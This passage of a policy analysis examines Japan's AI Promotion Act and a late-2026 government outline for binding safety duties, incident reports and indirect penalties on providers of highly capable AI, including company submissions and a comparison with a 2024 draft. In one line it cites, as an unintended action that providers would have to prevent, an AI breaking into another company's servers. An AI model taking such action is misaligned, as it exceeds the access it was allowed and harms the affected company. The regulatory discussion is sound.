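Under the AI Promotion Act, businesses "must" cooperate, including any company that uses AI in its work as well as those that build it. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes this as a non-binding duty to "endeavor to cooperate", but that is the Act's wording for research institutes and citizens. The state can also ask about anything relevant, including training data, which the draft's seven duties did not clearly cover. A company that refuses is arguably breaking the law, but the Act attaches no consequence to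 refusal.

The government might still embarrass such a company by naming it publicly. FPF cites Japanese press reports that it could do so in serious cases. The Act does not mention naming, so the power would presumably come from Article 16, which allows "other necessary measures." Naming could work well on a Japanese bank that cares about its reputation, but much less well on a distant developer like Halden.

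In *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, the law firm White & Case saw no major shift from Japan's earlier policy. The guidelines that the government published under the Act in December 2025 also cover foreign businesses. The government's draft AI budget for fiscal 2026 set aside 1.1 billion of 502.7 billion yen, or about 0.2%, for AI governance.

The Act leaves room for stricter rules. Its supplementary provisions require the government to review how the law is working in light of international trends and changes in society, and to act on the results if necessary, but they set no deadline for the review.

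## The government's 2026 plan for binding duties, compared with the draft

The government began to review the AI Promotion Act less than fourteen months after the law took full effect. On 28 October 2026, a working group of seven experts met at the Cabinet Office to consider binding rules for the most capable AI. About two weeks later, its secretariat proposed such rules, and by 27 November the government had the outline of a bill. Providers of advanced AI services would have to take safety measures and report serious incidents, and the state could penalise providers that defied it.

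### What reopened the question

The government set up the group because it feared that people might misuse very capable AI, or that the AI might behave unexpectedly, in ways that endangered lives. Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a news site that is not the agency Jiji Press, reported this in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討*. By 18 November, the group had narrowed the misuse to cyberattacks and terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The group wrote that these worries had grown since the start of 2026, according to the same site's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) also cited a rise in cyberattacks that use AI.

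The earlier study group's 2025 report relied on existing laws for nearly every risk it listed. The new group kept that as the general rule but made an exception for unknown risks and for harm on an unprecedented scale, which it thought existing laws could not handle.

The group also had a reason that would have been familiar to Tonomura and colleagues in 2024. Some businesses had not cooperated with the state's investigations under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act. The group did not name the businesses or describe the investigations. The businesses could have been obscure foreign developers, large American ones or Japanese companies that merely use AI, so this is weak evidence for either situation the drafters had imagined. But in 2024 the drafters had no example of a company that kept information from the Japanese government, and now there was at least one.

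At the first meeting, one member said that voluntary information-gathering worked in some places but not others, and that it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory. Another pointed out that Article 16 provides for analysing cases where someone's rights have already been harmed, and asked whether officials could demand a report when harm was only likely. A third noted that industry-specific laws apply close to the point of use, leaving the development and testing of models unregulated.

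The LDP had been less explicit in May, when a party subcommittee's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) called for a shift from the "strength of regulation" to the "design of trust", a slogan that could describe either guidelines or penalties. Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister who opened the October meeting, likewise said that debating whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough. On 9 November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told an international conference on AI security, hosted by the French government, that Japan would review the Act and related rules.

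### Safety measures, reports and orders

Under the secretariat's first proposal, on 11 November, only highly capable AI that posed specified types of risk would need a binding law. Existing laws and guidelines would cover all other AI. The proposal had four elements: a duty to take safety measures, reports to the state, a power to recommend improvements, and a power to order them, with a penalty for not complying.

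A week later the group considered, by correspondence, a fuller version that split the reporting duty in two. A company would have to report when its AI caused serious harm, and officials could demand information. The group said it was essential for the government to get information quickly when serious harm had occurred or might occur. It also proposed a larger role for AISI, which already tests models for safety, but did not settle what that role would be.

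After the 27 November meeting, Kyodo, another Japanese news agency, gave examples of the safety measures. According to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026), in *日本拟修改人工智能法*, companies would have to make their AI refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. They would also have to prevent unintended actions, such as the AI breaking into another company's servers.

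These examples make the duty look more demanding than the 2024 draft's organisational duties, which did not depend on how a model behaved. Under the new plan, officials could object if a model still answers dangerous questions.

### Indirect penalties

The working group proposed what it called "indirect" penalties, which apply when a company defies the state. It did not want to punish companies directly for how they develop or use AI.

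Suppose a company sells access to a model that readily explains how to make a biological weapon. With a direct penalty, the state could punish the company once it had proved that the company neglected its safety duty. With an indirect penalty, officials would first recommend better safeguards, then order the company to act if it ignored the recommendation, and penalize it only if it disobeyed the order. A company that fixed the model at the first request would face no penalty, even if somebody had already used the instructions.

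This is fair to companies, because a duty to "take safety measures" is vague, while an order specifies exactly what the state wants. But it gives a company little legal reason to be careful before officials take notice. Until then, the incentive would have to come from the threat of civil lawsuits or a bad reputation. The group knew of the alternative, since members had raised emergency orders and direct penalties at the October meeting as possibilities where public safety was at stake.

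It is less clear what happens to a company that hides an incident, and the bill will need to settle this. The group's list of provisions for the law included penalties for breaching "reporting duties", which should cover a failure to report serious harm. But when the group explained indirect penalties, it described them as penalties for companies that did not respond to officials' requests. Under that description, a company could hide an incident without penalty until officials asked about it.

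The size of the penalties is also uncertain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the Pakistani site Paktechstan, gives maximums of 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses and one year in prison for individuals. Faisal adds that officials could inspect companies' premises, name those that disobeyed, and penalise false reports. These details are plausible, but Faisal cites no source for them. The 18 November paper, the Jiji report and IT Home's summary of Kyodo give no figures.

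If the figures are right, the fine would be small by international standards. The working group's comparison listed a maximum of $1 million under California's law and similar state laws, and the ceiling under the EU's AI Act is far higher. A fine of 100 million yen would hardly matter to a leading AI company. A possible prison sentence might, though it would worry managers in Japan more than executives in the United States.

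### Which companies would have duties

The group also compared how other governments decide which models to regulate. The EU uses a threshold of 10^25 training operations, while California and other American states use 10^26 to define a frontier model. One member objected that the computing power needed would fall over time, so Japan should also measure what models can do.

The 18 November paper leaned towards that view. Its proposal would cover providers whose AI is capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm, and might exempt AI built for a narrow, low-risk purpose. It set no numerical threshold. A capability test would stay useful for longer than a threshold based on a count of operations, but a company may not know whether the law applies to its model until someone has run the test. Members had warned in October that companies become timid when they cannot tell whether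 a rule covers them.

The other condition is use in Japan. The group wanted to cover foreign services "as a matter of course" once people in Japan used them to a certain extent, and Kyodo reported that the test would be a certain number of users. This test is much clearer than the 2024 draft and would help companies see that they had duties, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attacker needs only one account, and it could be outside Japan, so a model with few Japanese users could still help somebody attack a Japanese hospital.

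The duties would fall on "AI service providers", meaning those who provide information-processing services that use AI. The change from "developer" to "provider" makes little difference for a company such as OpenAI, which sells access to models it has built. It could matter a lot for developers that release model weights for free, because they may provide no service at all. Members raised the problem of open-weight models with unknown developers at the first meeting, and the reported terms of the outline do not solve it. Models that a company has built but not released may also fall outside the duties, whereas the 2024 draft included a specific duty to protect their weights.

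A company that builds someone else's AI into its own product would probably have lighter duties or none. The group thought it reasonable for the upstream provider to take the safety measures, and urged caution about putting the same duties on downstream businesses. Halden AI, the hypothetical foreign developer, would therefore remain the main target, rather than the Japanese insurer using its model. But the new law might not cover the insurer's leak of medical details, because the group limited the law to events that seriously disrupt society.

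### The two plans side by side

| Feature | 2024 draft | 2026 outline |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of foundation models | Providers of AI services |
| How the state decides coverage | Scale and purpose of the model | Capability, and a certain level of use in Japan |
| Safety duties | Seven listed arrangements | One general duty to take safety measures |
| Who writes the detailed standards | Companies or their associations | Not reported |
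| Reports | Regular, with more on demand | After serious incidents, and on demand |
| Published reviews | Yes | None reported |
| Penalties | For breaching reporting duties or orders; one slide adds the organisational duties | For breaching reporting duties or orders |
| Foreign companies | Reach left open | Covered if used enough in Japan |
| AISI | Might receive companies' reports | Larger role, details open |

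The new plan's duty to report serious harm would largely fill the draft's gap on emergencies, but the plan seems to have dropped regular reports. Those reports would have informed officials about a developer's safety arrangements before anything went wrong. Without them, officials may know too little about a company to judge when to demand information from it.

The 2026 plan deals better with weak standards because the government would judge whether a company's measures were adequate. Under the draft, nobody could have rejected them. Faisal reports that AISI would carry out the technical assessments, so the scheme would depend heavily on AISI's expertise and access to models.

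Neither plan has a convincing way to enforce an order against a company with nothing in Japan. Kyodo reported that the government wanted to be able to act against "malicious" companies that refused to talk, according to IT Home's summary, *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026). The summary left open how Japan would protect its users in practice if the law covered American model companies. An order would be easier to enforce against an American company with a Tokyo office, but a company with nothing in Japan could ignore a recommendation, an order, a fine and any indirect penalties.

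### What the companies asked for

Six companies gave their views on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan. The Cabinet Office withheld the submissions from Sakana AI and OpenAI Japan. Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes three of the others.

Anthropic Japan went furthest in supporting regulation. It called voluntary efforts insufficient and backed clear rules with government oversight, but only for developers of the most advanced models. It wanted the law to require reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also asked that one evaluation and one report satisfy several countries, and that reports under the Hiroshima process count towards the legal duty.

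Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed any duties that a company would have to meet before releasing its AI. It wanted incident reporting to cover only cases that had caused serious damage in Japan, and to fit with existing reports on cyber incidents. It argued that any safety standards should apply to every provider, regardless of size, nationality or whether it released its model weights.

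SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer of language models, asked the government to demand only the information it needed and to avoid overburdening companies with requests for trade secrets. It also worried that if the rules did not cover foreign companies and servers, the whole burden would fall on Japanese developers.

The 18 November paper met several of these requests. The group promised to align the rules with those of other countries, take care with trade secrets, avoid duplicate paperwork and cover foreign services. It is unclear how much of this resulted from the companies' requests. Members had already called for effective rules on foreign companies on 28 October, two weeks before SB Intuitions did.

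The outline also departs from the companies' wishes in some respects. Google wanted reports only on actual damage, but officials could demand information when serious harm was only likely. Google also objected to duties before release, but the outline would require developers to make models refuse dangerous questions, which they would normally train a model to do before releasing it. Anthropic Japan asked for a stricter law on regular reporting than the government has proposed.

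### People from 2024

Three of the five people who wrote the draft, Ikegai, Tonomura and Atsushi Okada, sat on the working group. George Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired it. Ikegai and Okada also belonged to the expert panel above it, as the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回）議事概要* (2025) records. Shiozaki was one of the LDP politicians who ran the project team in 2023.

This overlap in people does not show that the 2026 outline came from the 2024 draft. The three authors and Miho Naganuma of Keidanren, who is also a member of the new group, had attended the February 2025 meeting that approved a law without penalties. The minutes of the October 2026 meeting do not attribute remarks to individuals, so it is unclear from them whether the authors argued for their old proposal.

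Nihon Jiji Shimbun, Jiji Press and Faisal do not mention the draft in their reports on the outline. The working group cited California and EU laws. The similarities could also have come from ordinary Japanese practice, since the 2020 platform law already escalates from recommendations to orders to penalties.

### Status of the bill

As of 29 November 2026, the plan was still an outline, with the capability threshold and the number of users undecided. The government aims to finish the bill early and submit it to parliament, according to *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), the fuller version of Jiji's report in Tuoi Tre News. Jiji gave no date. Faisal expects the government to submit the bill during the ordinary session of 2027, which usually opens in January.
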